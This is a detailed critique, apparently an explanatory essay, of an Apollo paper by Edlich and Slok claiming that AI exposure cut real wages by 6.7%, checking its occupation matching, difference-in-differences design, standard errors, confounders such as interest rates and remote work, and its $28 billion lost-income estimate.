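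The occupations that Apollo left out are about as large, on average, as the 321 that matched. Those 321 had an average of 186,534 jobs each in 2024, or about 60 million altogether. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the 84.7 million jobs in its May 2025 sample at about 55% of national employment, which implies a total of 154 million. The 500 or so omitted occupations must therefore account for around 94 million jobs.

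Table B1 helps show which occupations are missing. The paper says the table covers all 321 occupations, but it has only 307 rows, and none is for electricians, heavy truck drivers, janitors, cooks, waiters or financial managers. The only occupations listed from the SOC's management group are chief executives and general managers.

The lowest score in the table is 0.02, but Edlich and Slok report elsewhere that scores in their sample go down to zero. The printed rows average 0.178 and the full sample averages 0.171, so the 14 unprinted occupations must score close to zero. Fourteen is very few, given that about 30% of workers are in occupations that Anthropic scores at exactly zero. Edlich and Slok's matching may have treated many of these zeros as missing data, but that would explain at most about half of the missing jobs, and the paper gives no reason that would cover the rest.

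As a result, the comparison group does not represent the full range of work that AI has barely touched. Of its 296 printed occupations, 23 are types of college teacher. Edlich and Slok do not weight the wage comparison by employment, so forestry professors count as much as cashiers. Real pay for the 23 teaching occupations fell by an average of 1.8% between 2022 and 2024, which lowers the comparison group's average wage growth and makes Apollo's gap smaller.

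Adding the missing service jobs would probably make the gap larger, because the few low-paid service occupations in the table mostly did well. Hotel desk clerks had real wage gains of 6.8%, and restaurant hosts had gains of 5.1%. But if the gap grew because restaurants had trouble finding staff after the pandemic, it would not be evidence about AI.

The omissions weaken the alternative explanation, raised by Axios, that data center construction pushed up electricians' pay. Their pay could have affected the result only if electricians are in one of the 14 unprinted rows. Construction laborers are in the table, with a real gain of 3.0%, so data center construction could still have affected the result somewhat through their pay.

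### Inflation and headcounts

Edlich and Slok adjust wages for inflation with the CPI-U, the consumer price index for urban households. The adjustment has no effect on the 6.7%, because their comparison uses the logarithm of the real wage, which can be split in two:

log(real wage) = log(wage in current dollars) − log(price index)

The second term is the same for every occupation in a given year, so the regression would also give 6.7% on unadjusted pay. The adjustment matters only for questions about a single occupation, such as whether programmers can buy less than they could in 2022.

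For headcounts, Edlich and Slok use the Current Population Survey (CPS), which interviews about 60,000 households a month. They say they need it because the BLS employer survey leaves out small firms and covers only 77 million of 170 million workers. But BLS does survey small workplaces, and it scales up its sample to represent all the jobs within the survey's scope. Edlich and Slok seem to have mistaken the number of jobs in the sample for the number the survey represents.

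The CPS is still useful because the employer survey excludes the self-employed, most farms and private households. But the $28 billion estimate of lost income multiplies a wage effect measured among employees by a headcount that includes the self-employed, whose earnings the paper does not measure. Edlich and Slok also say they divided 5.8 million workers by a workforce of about 145 million to get a share of 3.7%, but that division gives 4.0%. A share of 3.7% would require a workforce of about 157 million.

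## The before-and-after comparison and its main result

Edlich and Slok estimate the effect of AI with difference-in-differences. The method is simple enough to follow with two invented occupations and two periods.

### Comparing two changes

Suppose billing clerks start to use AI heavily in 2023 and gardeners do not.

| Average real pay | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing clerks | $40,000 | $42,000 | +5% |
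| Gardeners | $30,000 | $33,000 | +10% |

Someone who looked only at the clerks might conclude that AI raised their pay by 5%. But gardeners' pay rose by 10% without AI, so something else was pushing pay up. Someone who looked only at the "after" column might conclude that AI is worth $9,000 a year, although clerks already earned $10,000 more than gardeners. Difference-in-differences avoids both mistakes by subtracting one change from the other:

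effect = (clerks after − clerks before) − (gardeners after − gardeners before)

If the clerks' pay had also risen by 10%, they would earn $44,000. They earn $42,000, which is 4.5% less. Under this method, that shortfall counts as an effect of AI, even though the clerks got a raise.

This is correct only if the clerks' pay would have risen by 10% without AI. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a set of test problems in causal inference, defines it as the two groups' average outcomes following parallel paths without treatment. The groups can start at different levels of pay. The method can't measure AI's effect on pay in general. If AI lowered everyone's pay by 5%, the two changes would be equal and the estimated effect would be zero.

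### The equation

With 321 occupations and 11 years, Edlich and Slok do the same subtraction with a regression:

log(real wage) = α + β(Post × Exposure) + occupation effect + year effect + error

Post is 0 for 2015–2022 and 1 for 2023–2025. According to the paper's description, Exposure is 1 for the 11 high-exposure occupations and 0 for the rest. Their product is therefore 1 only for high-exposure occupations in 2023 or later.

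The occupation effects absorb lasting differences in pay, such as the gap between surgeons and cashiers. The year effects absorb anything that moves pay equally in every occupation, such as inflation. The constant, α, sets the overall level, and the error is whatever remains for one occupation in one year. The coefficient β is the difference-in-differences estimate.

As *Inference with few treated units* (2025) explains, if every occupation had data for every year, the regression would be equivalent to calculating the change in each occupation's average log pay from before to after 2023, then comparing the average change in the two groups. The data have gaps, so the match is only approximate.

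The regression accounts for 98.9% of the variation in log pay. Nearly all of this fit must come from the occupation effects, since surgeons earn more than cashiers every year, so it isn't evidence that AI affects pay.

### The estimates

Edlich and Slok run the regression once for pay and once for employment. The table gives their coefficients and standard errors, with the percentages and 95% confidence intervals these imply.

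| | Coefficient | Standard error | In percent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pay | −0.0667 | 0.0181 | −6.5% | −9.7% to −3.1% |
| Employment | −0.0639 | 0.0870 | −6.2% | −20.9% to +11.3% |

(The paper's 6.7% treats the log difference as a percentage, a common approximation. The exact figure is 6.5%.)

The two coefficients are almost identical. Only the pay result is statistically significant, because the standard error for employment is nearly five times as large. Employment varies more than pay: between 2022 and 2024, the standard deviation of the change across occupations was 13.8% for employment and 6.1% for real pay. This test could have detected a fall in employment in exposed occupations only if it was about 16% or more relative to other occupations.

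The paper's phrase "no detectable employment effects" is accurate. Slok (2026), in *AI lowers wages but doesn't cut jobs*, went further, writing on the day of publication that employment levels "remain unchanged." The data are compatible with no change, but also with the loss of a fifth of the jobs. If employment had really also fallen by 6%, weaker demand for this work would be a more obvious explanation than firms keeping the gains from AI.

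### Levels and growth

The wage coefficient compares average pay in 2023–2025 with average pay in 2015–2022. Pay in exposed occupations, relative to pay elsewhere, was about 6.5% lower in the later years than in the earlier ones. This figure is a difference in pay levels, not a rate of growth.

Edlich and Slok describe the main result as a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" in their abstract and as growth "about 6.7 percentage points slower" in their results. These would be very different findings if growth meant annual growth. For an occupation where real pay normally rises by 3% a year, a 6.7% decline in growth would leave it rising by 2.8%. A decline of 6.7 percentage points would mean that pay fell by 3.7% a year and, after three years, was 18% below where it would otherwise have been. The second description is defensible only if "growth" means the total change from one period's average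 to the other's.

Press reports repeated the ambiguity. Axios and Lichtenberg both wrote that wage growth was 6.7 percentage points lower, while The Next Web wrote that wages "grew 6.7% more slowly." A reader could easily take any of these for an annual rate.

The midpoints of the two periods are five and a half years apart, so a gap that opened steadily would have grown by about 1.2% a year.

### Two groups or a sliding scale

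A bigger problem with the 6.7% is that Edlich and Slok say they compared 11 high-exposure occupations with the rest, but their results suggest the main regression used the exposure score itself. If so, the coefficient measures the difference between an occupation with a score of 0 and one with a score of 1, even though no occupation in the data scores above 0.745.

The paper's separate estimate for blue-collar workers is the clearest evidence that it used a regression on the exposure score rather than a two-group comparison. The estimate is a coefficient of −0.38 with a standard error of 0.24. None of the 11 high-exposure occupations is blue-collar, so a two-group comparison among blue-collar occupations would have no exposed group and could not produce an estimate. A regression can produce one because scores vary slightly among blue-collar occupations.

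The standard errors provide a second check on whether the regression used the exposure score itself or compared two groups. In the usual software for this kind of regression, dividing the constant's standard error by the standard error of β gives the average value of Post × Exposure across all observations. For employment, that is 0.0043 divided by 0.0870, or 0.049. In a two-group comparison, the product would equal 1 for at most 33 of the 3,296 observations, so its average would be at most 0.010. With the score itself, the average would be about 0.050, since the mean score is 0.171 and about 29% of observations come from 2023 or later.

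This would also explain why the estimated gap drops below 2% when Edlich and Slok rerun the comparison with other cutoffs. A two-group regression probably could not have produced the blue-collar result, though it is hard to be certain without their code.

If this reading is right, the gap between the two groups is about 3.1%, less than half the headline 6.7%, because the average exposure score is 0.63 in the high-exposure occupations and about 0.16 in the other 310. The result would still be statistically significant, because rescaling exposure changes the coefficient and its standard error in the same proportion. But the $28 billion estimate of lost income would be too high if it applies the full 6.7% to workers in the 11 occupations. The smaller gap would also be more plausible. Because the government survey pools old and new wages, pay would have had to drop suddenly by about 6% after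 ChatGPT to produce the smaller gap, compared with 13% for the headline figure.

### Standard errors with 11 occupations

If the paper did compare two groups, its standard errors are probably too small. Edlich and Slok cluster them by occupation, which accounts for the close relationship between an occupation's pay in one year and the next. Clustering works well when both groups are large. *Inference with few treated units* stresses that the number of exposed units matters, not their share of the total, so a large comparison group can't make up for having only 11 exposed occupations. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, warns that enlarging the comparison group can even make false positives more common.

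This is because the calculation estimates uncertainty partly from how much the exposed occupations differ from their own average. A single exposed occupation is its own average, so it shows no variation, however unusual its pay was that year. In that case, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) cites examples with few exposed units in which a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them more than 60% of the time.

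Having 11 occupations is much better than having one. If they varied independently and by similar amounts, a rough correction would widen the interval for pay from 3.1–9.7% to about 2.4–10.3%, which still excludes zero. One established remedy is the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with a different cluster left out each time. In simulations for a related estimator, *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) found it much more reliable than the standard methods, although it could also give too many false positives when few clusters were exposed.

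The assumption of independence is harder to defend. The 11 occupations belong to only six of the major groups in the government's classification. Programmers, database architects and software testers are all in computing, while customer service representatives, data entry keyers and statistical assistants are all in office support. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that a shock to a whole cluster does not average out, no matter how many people are in it. A slump in technology hiring could reduce pay in all three computing occupations, and clustering by occupation would count this as three separate pieces of evidence.

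A regression on the score would use differences among all 321 occupations, so having only 11 above the cutoff would matter much less. The regression would still be vulnerable to shocks that hit many exposed occupations together.

### Pay before ChatGPT

A steady fall of 1.2% a year in the relative pay of exposed occupations, starting in 2015, would produce roughly the same coefficient as a sudden drop in 2023. Attributing the result to AI therefore requires evidence that pay in these occupations was keeping pace with pay in others before ChatGPT.

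Economists usually look for this with an event study, which estimates the gap for each year relative to a base year. If the gaps stay close to zero through 2022 and then turn negative, parallel trends look plausible. If the gaps were already widening before then, the before-and-after comparison reflects an older trend. Even stable gaps before 2022 would not prove the assumption, which concerns what would have happened after 2022 without AI. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) describes it as untestable when treatment begins for everyone at the same time, as it did with ChatGPT.

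Edlich and Slok include event-study charts for pay and employment, but they do not discuss what happened to relative pay before 2023, list the yearly estimates or report a test for earlier trends. These are serious omissions in a paper that presents "early causal evidence." The changes in occupation codes may also leave the charts with little baseline data.

Azar and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. After linking old and new occupation codes in the same government survey, they found no systematic difference in pay trends between occupations with high and low theoretical exposure from 2018 to 2022. The gap between the two groups was statistically insignificant in 2023, 6.7% in 2024 and 4.9% in 2025. The 2025 figure matches Apollo's headline result only by coincidence, because the two studies measure exposure differently. One would expect a delayed effect if AI lowered pay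 gradually and the survey data reflected the change with a lag. But the study covered only office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services, so the similar trends it found before 2022 do not establish parallel trends across all 321 of Apollo's occupations.

### Interest rates, trade and immigration

Even if earlier trends were flat, another shock could have hit the same occupations at about the same time. The rise in interest rates is the strongest candidate. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of increases in forty years in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

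In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) analyzed more than 238 million US job postings. Both work for Google, which has an interest in showing that AI does not destroy jobs, but their evidence on timing is strong. Openings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and dropped sharply over the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in these occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of workers in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries among the most sensitive to the cost of capital. They also found that openings fell further in exposed occupations than in others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible.

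They did not study whether the slump affected pay. It plausibly did, because workers with fewer outside offers have less bargaining power. If the slump began in spring 2022, its effect on pay would appear mainly in the years that Apollo counts as "after," because only one of the six survey panels behind the government's May 2022 wage estimates came after the first rate increase.

Business adoption of AI was also low at first. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of firms with 250 or more employees told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. Workers may have been using ChatGPT on their own, but this is unlikely to have had much effect on an occupation's pay in 2023.

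Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tested the interest-rate explanation more directly. They used monthly records of unemployment claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each major group of occupations. The risk began to rise in exposed occupations in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. When they dated the effect of AI from that release, as Apollo did, they found a large and highly significant increase in risk. When they also allowed the effect of interest rates to differ with exposure, this increase was no longer significant. The rise from early 2022 also appeared when they measured exposure with Claude usage data.

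These results show that the effect of interest rates can easily look like the effect of AI in a design like Apollo's. They do not show that this happened in Apollo's paper, because unemployment claims cover only people who lost their jobs, and pay may follow a different path. The data also include only one series of interest rates and one release of ChatGPT, so separating their effects depends heavily on small differences in timing.

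Iscenko and Curto Millet had criticized the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's research on young workers. The Lab (2026) reported that with added fixed effects, the employment changes begin later but keep growing, to about 16% by October 2025. An effect still growing two years after most of the Federal Reserve's rate increases is harder to attribute to them.

Slok had warned against this confusion in February 2026, when he argued in Apollo's *Confusing AI with Fed Hikes* that people were blaming ChatGPT for too much of the decline in employment in exposed industries. Rate increases, uncertainty over trade policy and a slowdown in immigration had hit many of the same industries since late 2022, and he thought the likely cause was some combination of these and AI. The July paper does not cite the note or try to separate AI's effects from those of any of the other three factors.

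Slok's note was about employment, and the three shocks may affect pay differently. Higher rates and trade uncertainty should weaken both hiring and pay in the industries they hit. Lower immigration reduces the supply of workers, which would tend to raise pay. It could have widened Apollo's gap only if it raised pay more in the comparison occupations, such as farmworkers and construction laborers.

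### Remote work

Remote work is an alternative explanation because it spread through many of the same jobs as AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to generative AI and their suitability for remote work. Software developers and technical writers rank near the top on both measures, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom.

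Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When they included both in the same regression, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They explain the remote work effect by arguing that junior staff are harder to supervise and train from a distance.

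They study whom firms hire, while Apollo studies what firms pay. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes research by Mask that offers a more direct comparison. He used the nearly three years between the start of the pandemic and the release of ChatGPT to isolate the effect of remote work. New workers in occupations where remote work is common earned about 1.8% less per hour, possibly because people accept lower pay in return for working at home.

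A 1.8% loss is too small to explain a 6.7% gap, but it would be more than half of a 3.1% gap. The comparison is loose because Mask studied new workers, while Apollo's figures cover everyone in an occupation. Also, remote work spread in 2020, so part of its effect on pay should already be in Apollo's "before" years.

Other researchers have found that remote work explains less. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used survey questions about telework and found that the decline among young workers was almost the same after controlling for changes in telework. For pay, Azar and colleagues estimated a coefficient on AI exposure of −0.094 without a control for remote work and −0.078 with one, so remote work seems to account for about a sixth of the relationship.

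### The case for adding no controls

Edlich and Slok do not control for interest rates, remote work or anything else beyond the occupation and year effects. They argue that characteristics such as education and industry don't need controls because the occupation effects already absorb anything about an occupation that stays the same. They avoid controlling for characteristics that change over time because AI might have changed them, a problem economists call "bad controls." For example, if AI reduced job openings for programmers and this held down their pay, controlling for openings would hide part of the effect they want to measure.

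The second reason is sound, but the first does not address the main problem. Occupation effects remove the influence of a fixed characteristic only if that influence also stays the same. Programmers worked largely in technology and finance in both 2019 and 2023, but this probably hurt their pay more in 2023, when interest rates were much higher. An occupation effect cannot absorb that change, and neither can a year effect, because cashiers were less affected by it.

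A standard way to avoid bad controls is to measure a characteristic before ChatGPT, so that AI cannot have affected it, and let its influence vary from year to year. Azar and colleagues did this with each occupation's share of remote job postings in 2021 and 2022. To account for interest rates, they compared occupations only within the same detailed industry and year, so that a programmer at a bank is compared with other bank employees. They still found that pay in the more exposed occupations fell behind, by an average of 4.6% over 2023–2025.

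This is the best reason to think that Apollo's result is not just a product of interest rates or remote work. The size of the effect is much less certain. Azar and colleagues reweighted their data to make high- and low-exposure occupations more comparable, and without that step their estimate drops to about 1.3%. They also acknowledge that the effect can be read as causal only if any remaining shocks after 2022 are unrelated to AI exposure.

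Edlich and Slok's caveat about the pandemic is vaguer. They don't say which "post-pandemic labor market dynamics" they mean or which way the bias might run.

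## Checking the main result against the paper's own tables

Edlich and Slok published enough figures for readers to check the 6.7% result without rerunning the regression. The calculations below are not in their paper. They use its rounded figures and mostly assume that every occupation has data for every year, so the results are approximate.

### Three cutoffs

Edlich and Slok took their cutoff of 0.5 from the consulting firm PwC. To show that their result does not depend on it, they repeated the comparison with cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6. The table gives their estimates as percentages, with standard errors in parentheses. The counts of occupations come from Table B1.

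| Cutoff | Occupations at or above it | Real pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | About 35 | −1.9 (0.8) | −2.8 (4.5) |
| 0.5 | 11 | −6.7 (1.8) | −6.4 (8.7) |
| 0.6 | 7 | −1.7 (1.4) | −7.2 (8.1) |

The 6.7% estimate is more than three times as large as either of the other two, although Edlich and Slok write that it "sits between these estimates." They see a gradient, in which stricter cutoffs pick out more heavily affected jobs. If so, the loss should be largest at the 0.6 cutoff, but the estimate there is the smallest of the three and not statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significance to the small number of occupations above 0.6. That explains a wide margin of error, but not why the estimate is so much lower.

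Suppose all three estimates compare two groups. Of the 11 occupations, seven score above 0.6 and four score between 0.5 and 0.6. An average loss of 6.7% across all 11 adds up to about 73 percentage points. The seven lost an average of 1.7%, or 12 points in total, so the other four must have lost 61 points, or about 15% each. The comparison group at 0.6 includes those four occupations, but allowing for this barely changes the answer. By the same arithmetic, the 24 occupations between 0.4 and 0.5 must have gained about 0.3%.

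The next table compares these implied changes with the average changes in real pay in Table B1. The implied changes are relative to the 310 occupations below 0.5.

| Score | Occupations | Relative change implied by the cutoffs | Change in real pay, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 7 | −2% | +0.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 4 | −15% | −2.8% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 24 | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| Below 0.4 | 286 | About 0 | +0.4% |

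It is hard to see why AI would cost the most exposed workers 2%, slightly less exposed workers 15%, and the next group nothing. The four occupations in the narrow band did have the worst pay growth between 2022 and 2024, so part of the peak at 0.5 may be real. But they fell behind by about 3 points, far less than 15.

### Redefined occupations

The 2018 revision of the occupation codes is an obvious possible cause of the drop in average pay, because it affected three of the four occupations in the narrow band (database architects, software testers, and financial and investment analysts) but only two of the seven above it. If BLS began to count different people under a code, average pay for that code could drop even if no one's pay was cut.

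However, the four losses have to add up to about 60 points, which is too much for this explanation. Database architects and software testers have data under their current codes only from 2021, so their losses would have to show up after 2021 and 2022. In Table B1, their real pay fell by just 2.7% and 2.9% between 2022 and 2024. Statistical assistants, the fourth occupation, kept their code throughout, and their real pay fell by 5.4%.

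Edlich and Slok might instead have filled in 2019 and 2020 from the merged categories that BLS published in those years. Testers would then appear to lose about 12%, because BLS had merged them with software developers, who are far more numerous and better paid. In May 2024, according to BLS, developers averaged $144,570 and testers $110,260. But database architects would appear to gain about 7%, because BLS had merged them with lower-paid database administrators, so the two errors would mostly cancel out.

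Financial analysts would therefore have to account for almost 50 points of the drop. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put their average pay at $103,020 in May 2021, the first year under the new definition, and $116,490 in May 2024. Consumer prices rose by about 16% in that time, so real pay fell by only about 2%. The change of definition would have to explain the rest of the drop, which would require real pay in 2015–2018 to have been about twice its 2021 level.

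This is not plausible. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2020*, the revision turned two occupations, financial analysts and other financial specialists, into three by adding financial risk specialists. Risk specialists averaged $119,930 in May 2024, close to the pay of financial analysts, so moving some of them to another code could not have halved the average. The new codes may have distorted the 6.7% somewhat, but they do not explain why the estimate is so much higher at 0.5 than at the other cutoffs.

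### A score in place of a yes/no group

A better explanation is that the main regression used the exposure score itself, while the reruns at 0.4 and 0.6 compared two groups. This contradicts the paper's appendix, where Edlich and Slok say they used a yes/no variable with a coefficient of −0.0667. But the blue-collar estimates and the standard errors were already evidence that the main regression used the score, and the paper's tables contain more.

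The highest score among the blue-collar occupations in Table B1 is 0.12, far too low for any of them to count as highly exposed, so a yes/no variable could not produce an estimate. Yet the paper reports a coefficient of 2.02 for blue-collar employment. If this were the effect of belonging to a high-exposure group, AI would have multiplied blue-collar employment by 7.5. The coefficient is unremarkable as a slope, because it describes a move from a score of 0 to a score of 1, and blue-collar scores differ by only a few hundredths. A difference of 0.05 would correspond to about 10% more employment, with a large margin of error.

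The constant in the main regression provides separate evidence. Gould, in *Interpreting the intercept in the fixed-effects model*, explains how Stata, a widely used statistics package, calculates it. Stata subtracts each group's average from the data and then adds the overall average back in. For pay, this gives:

constant = average log pay − β × average of (Post × Exposure)

When errors are clustered by occupation, each occupation's errors cancel out within its cluster, so all the uncertainty in the constant comes from β. The constant's standard error therefore equals β's standard error multiplied by the average of Post × Exposure. For pay, that average is 0.0009 divided by 0.0181, or 0.050, which, like the employment figure, matches the exposure score rather than a yes/no group.

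Edlich and Slok don't name their software, and another package might calculate the constant differently. But *reghdfe and _cons*, a thread on a Stata forum, describes the same procedure for a popular command that handles several sets of fixed effects, as this regression requires. Both regressions also give the value predicted from the score, which would be quite a coincidence if the software used a different method.

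The employment estimates contain a weaker clue. The 11 occupations at the 0.5 cutoff should normally give a more precise estimate than the seven at 0.6. Scaling the standard error at 0.6 by the number of occupations would give about 6.5 points at 0.5, but the paper's figure is 8.7. That figure could still be correct, since employment in the four extra occupations may have varied unusually widely.

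Using the score would also make the three pay estimates compatible. If pay falls by 6.67% for every full point of exposure, a comparison of two groups should show a gap of about 2.5% at the 0.4 cutoff, 3.1% at 0.5 and 3.4% at 0.6. The published estimates of 1.9% at 0.4 and 1.7% at 0.6 are lower, but within the usual margin of error. If this explanation is right, the paper does not contain the two-group estimate that its abstract describes.

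This is an inference. The line of the authors' code that creates the exposure variable would show whether they converted the scores to zeros and ones before running the main regression. If they did not, converting them should reduce the estimate from 6.7% to about 2% or 3%, and the blue-collar column should disappear. Other researchers could try this with public data, but they would first have to work out how Edlich and Slok arrived at their 321 occupations.

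If the code showed that the Apollo paper used a yes/no variable after all, most of the 6.7% would come from the four occupations in the narrow band, which employ only about 11% of the workers in the high-exposure group. Whichever variable it used, 6.7% is a poor description of what happened to a typical worker in these jobs.

### What happened in the 11 occupations

The table lists the high-exposure occupations and their changes between 2022 and 2024, taken from Table B1. The share of all US workers comes from a chart in the paper.

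| Occupation | Score | Share of workers | Employment | Real pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | 0.24% | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | 1.73% | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | 0.14% | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Medical records specialists | 0.67 | 0.12% | +0.1% | +2.1% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 0.65 | 0.33% | +7.8% | +2.1% |
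| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | 0.03% | −11.5% | −1.5% |
| Sales representatives, wholesale and manufacturing (non-technical) | 0.63 | 0.70% | −0.5% | −1.3% |
| Database architects | 0.58 | 0.08% | +3.7% | −2.7% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.57 | 0.25% | +16.9% | −0.2% |
| Software testers | 0.52 | 0.05% | +1.7% | −2.9% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | 0.02% | −12.1% | −5.4% |

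Real pay in these occupations fell by 0.9% on average, while in the other 310 it rose by 0.4%. This gap of 1.3 points is in the direction that Edlich and Slok report, but changes in pay varied so much within the group that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

The average gives customer service, with 1.73% of the workforce, the same weight as statistical assistance, with 0.02%. Weighted by number of workers, average real pay in the 11 occupations rose by about 0.8%. The rise comes from customer service, which employs almost half of the group and where pay rose by 2.6%. Without customer service, the weighted average fell by 0.8%. Nearly two-thirds of the workers whom Edlich and Slok describe as "bearing some wage costs of AI adoption" were in occupations where average real pay rose.

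Those workers could still have fallen behind others. Several large occupations in the comparison group also did well, including cashiers (3.1%), registered nurses (3.0%) and general office clerks (3.0%), so weighting both groups by employment might still show a gap. That calculation would need headcounts for the comparison occupations, which the paper does not report.

The employment column fits poorly with the claim that AI has affected pay rather than jobs. Employment fell by an average of 2.8% in the 11 occupations and rose by 1.7% elsewhere. That gap of 4.5 points is larger than the gap in pay, though employment varies so much that it could easily be due to chance. Customer service and data entry show the reverse of the paper's pattern, with fewer jobs and higher pay. Programmers had fewer jobs and lower pay. Only database architects, financial analysts and software testers combined lower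 pay with steady or growing employment, and they make up about a tenth of the workers. Adding the sales representatives, whose numbers barely changed, brings the share to 29%.

Table B1 doesn't have to match the regression result, because it compares only two years, while the regression also reflects what happened before 2022 and after 2024. But the table still limits how a 6.7% gap could have developed.

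If pay in the 11 occupations kept pace with pay elsewhere until 2022, the yearly gaps from 2023 to 2025 would have to add up to 20 points to average 6.7%. The gap was 1.3 points in 2024 and probably no larger in 2023, so the gap in 2025 would have to be more than 17 points. That is not credible, particularly in a survey that pools three years of data. Even an average gap of 3.1% would require a gap of nearly 7 points in 2025.

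More likely, pay in exposed occupations was already slipping before 2022, and so before ChatGPT's release. This isn't certain, because some occupations are missing years of data.

### 5.8 million workers and $28 billion

Edlich and Slok got 5.8 million workers by adding up the household survey's headcounts for the 11 occupations. For some occupations, these headcounts differ greatly from what employers report. The paper's share for programmers implies about 380,000 programmers, but employers reported 109,870 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. People who write software may call themselves programmers more often than their employers call them that.

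The share of 3.7% fits total employment in the employer survey, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at 155.5 million for May 2025, but not the paper's workforce of 145 million. The shares for the individual occupations also add up to 3.7%, so the paper probably uses a total of about 155.5 million throughout. The error is small and doesn't affect the estimate of lost income.

The paper's formula for lost income allows a different wage effect for each occupation, but Edlich and Slok report no such effects, so they presumably used the same 6.67% for all of them. Working backward, $28 billion implies average pay of about $72,000:

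5.8 million × $72,000 × 6.67% ≈ $28 billion

The $72,000 average is plausible, if slightly high. Seven of the 11 occupations employ three-quarters of the workers, and BLS pay figures for those seven give a weighted average of about $67,000. The figures range from $46,590 for customer service representatives in May 2025 to $142,620 for database architects in May 2024. The other four occupations would have to average about $90,000 for the overall average to reach $72,000.

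The result depends far more on the wage effect than on average pay. The table applies each of the paper's estimates to the same workers.

| Basis of the estimate | Pay gap | Lost income per year |
|---|---|---|
| Headline estimate | 6.67% | $28 billion |
| Gap between the groups if the regression used the score | 3.1% | $13 billion |
| Cutoff of 0.4 | 1.89% | $7.9 billion |
| Cutoff of 0.6 | 1.74% | $7.3 billion |

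Using one wage effect for every occupation also produces odd results. About $8.5 billion of the $28 billion comes from customer service representatives, whose real pay grew faster than average between 2022 and 2024. Market research analysts and medical records specialists, whose pay also grew faster than average, account for another $3.7 billion.

Edlich and Slok nevertheless call $28 billion a "conservative lower-bound estimate," because the 5.8 million excludes workers in related occupations who might also be affected, and because data from Claude alone probably understate how widely people use AI. Both reasons concern the number of workers affected, so the estimated loss per worker could still be too high. Even if the method is sound, the 95% confidence interval for the wage effect gives a range of about $13 billion to $43 billion.

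Axios reported that affected workers "lost out on $28 billion annually as a result." But the gap is measured relative to a comparison group, so part of the $28 billion may reflect that group's gains rather than losses in the 11 occupations.

There is a better argument for a larger total that the paper does not make. If the regression did use the score, and pay falls in proportion to exposure, then workers below the cutoff are losing income too. The average score of 0.171 would mean a loss of about 1.1% across the 321 occupations, or about $46 billion a year for their roughly 60 million jobs at average US pay. This assumes that large occupations have the same average score as small ones, and that the effect is linear even down to occupations where almost nobody uses AI. The paper tests neither assumption.

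Errors in the exposure scores can also make the estimate too large or too small. Random errors would usually pull a regression coefficient toward zero, so the true effect would be larger than the estimate. But Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that the errors in scores from chat records are not random, because the scores partly reflect which occupations a platform's users come from. When they changed only the platform behind the scores, the estimated change in employment after ChatGPT's release varied by a factor of 1.9, and data from the consumer and business channels of a single AI company gave effects with opposite signs. Yin and Ogut studied employment, so the sensitivity for pay may be different.

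## Results by pay level and type of work

Edlich and Slok also split the 321 occupations by pay, type of work and number of workers, and reran the regression within each group. Each estimate compares more exposed occupations with less exposed ones in the same group, for instance low-paid office jobs with other low-paid jobs. They conclude that the burden of AI falls "disproportionately on the least economically secure workers."

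The table gives the coefficients multiplied by 100, which is close to a percentage for small effects, with standard errors in parentheses. One asterisk marks significance at the 10% level, two at 5% and three at 1%. The quartiles are four groups ranked by average pay in 2015–2022.

| Group | Observations | Real pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid quartile | 559 | −10.7*** (3.1) | +0.2 (16.0) |
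| Second quartile | 645 | −5.7 (4.3) | −52.6** (25.4) |
| Third quartile | 902 | −4.1* (2.3) | +7.0 (13.8) |
| Highest-paid quartile | 1,190 | −2.8 (2.8) | −8.7 (11.6) |
| Management and professional | 2,035 | −4.0* (2.1) | −0.1 (9.3) |
| Sales and office | 627 | −7.3** (3.4) | −6.1 (19.7) |
| Service | 239 | −24.3*** (3.6) | −32.1** (11.6) |

The lowest-paid quartile has 17% of the observations and the highest-paid has 36%. Edlich and Slok probably set the quartile boundaries using all the occupations in the government survey, then lost many low-paid ones when they matched the data.

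### Pay quartiles

Only the lowest-paid quartile has a pay loss that is significant at the usual 5% level. In their text, Edlich and Slok list this loss alongside losses of 5.4% in the second quartile and 4.0% in the third. They don't mention there that the second-quartile estimate is not significant and that the third-quartile estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

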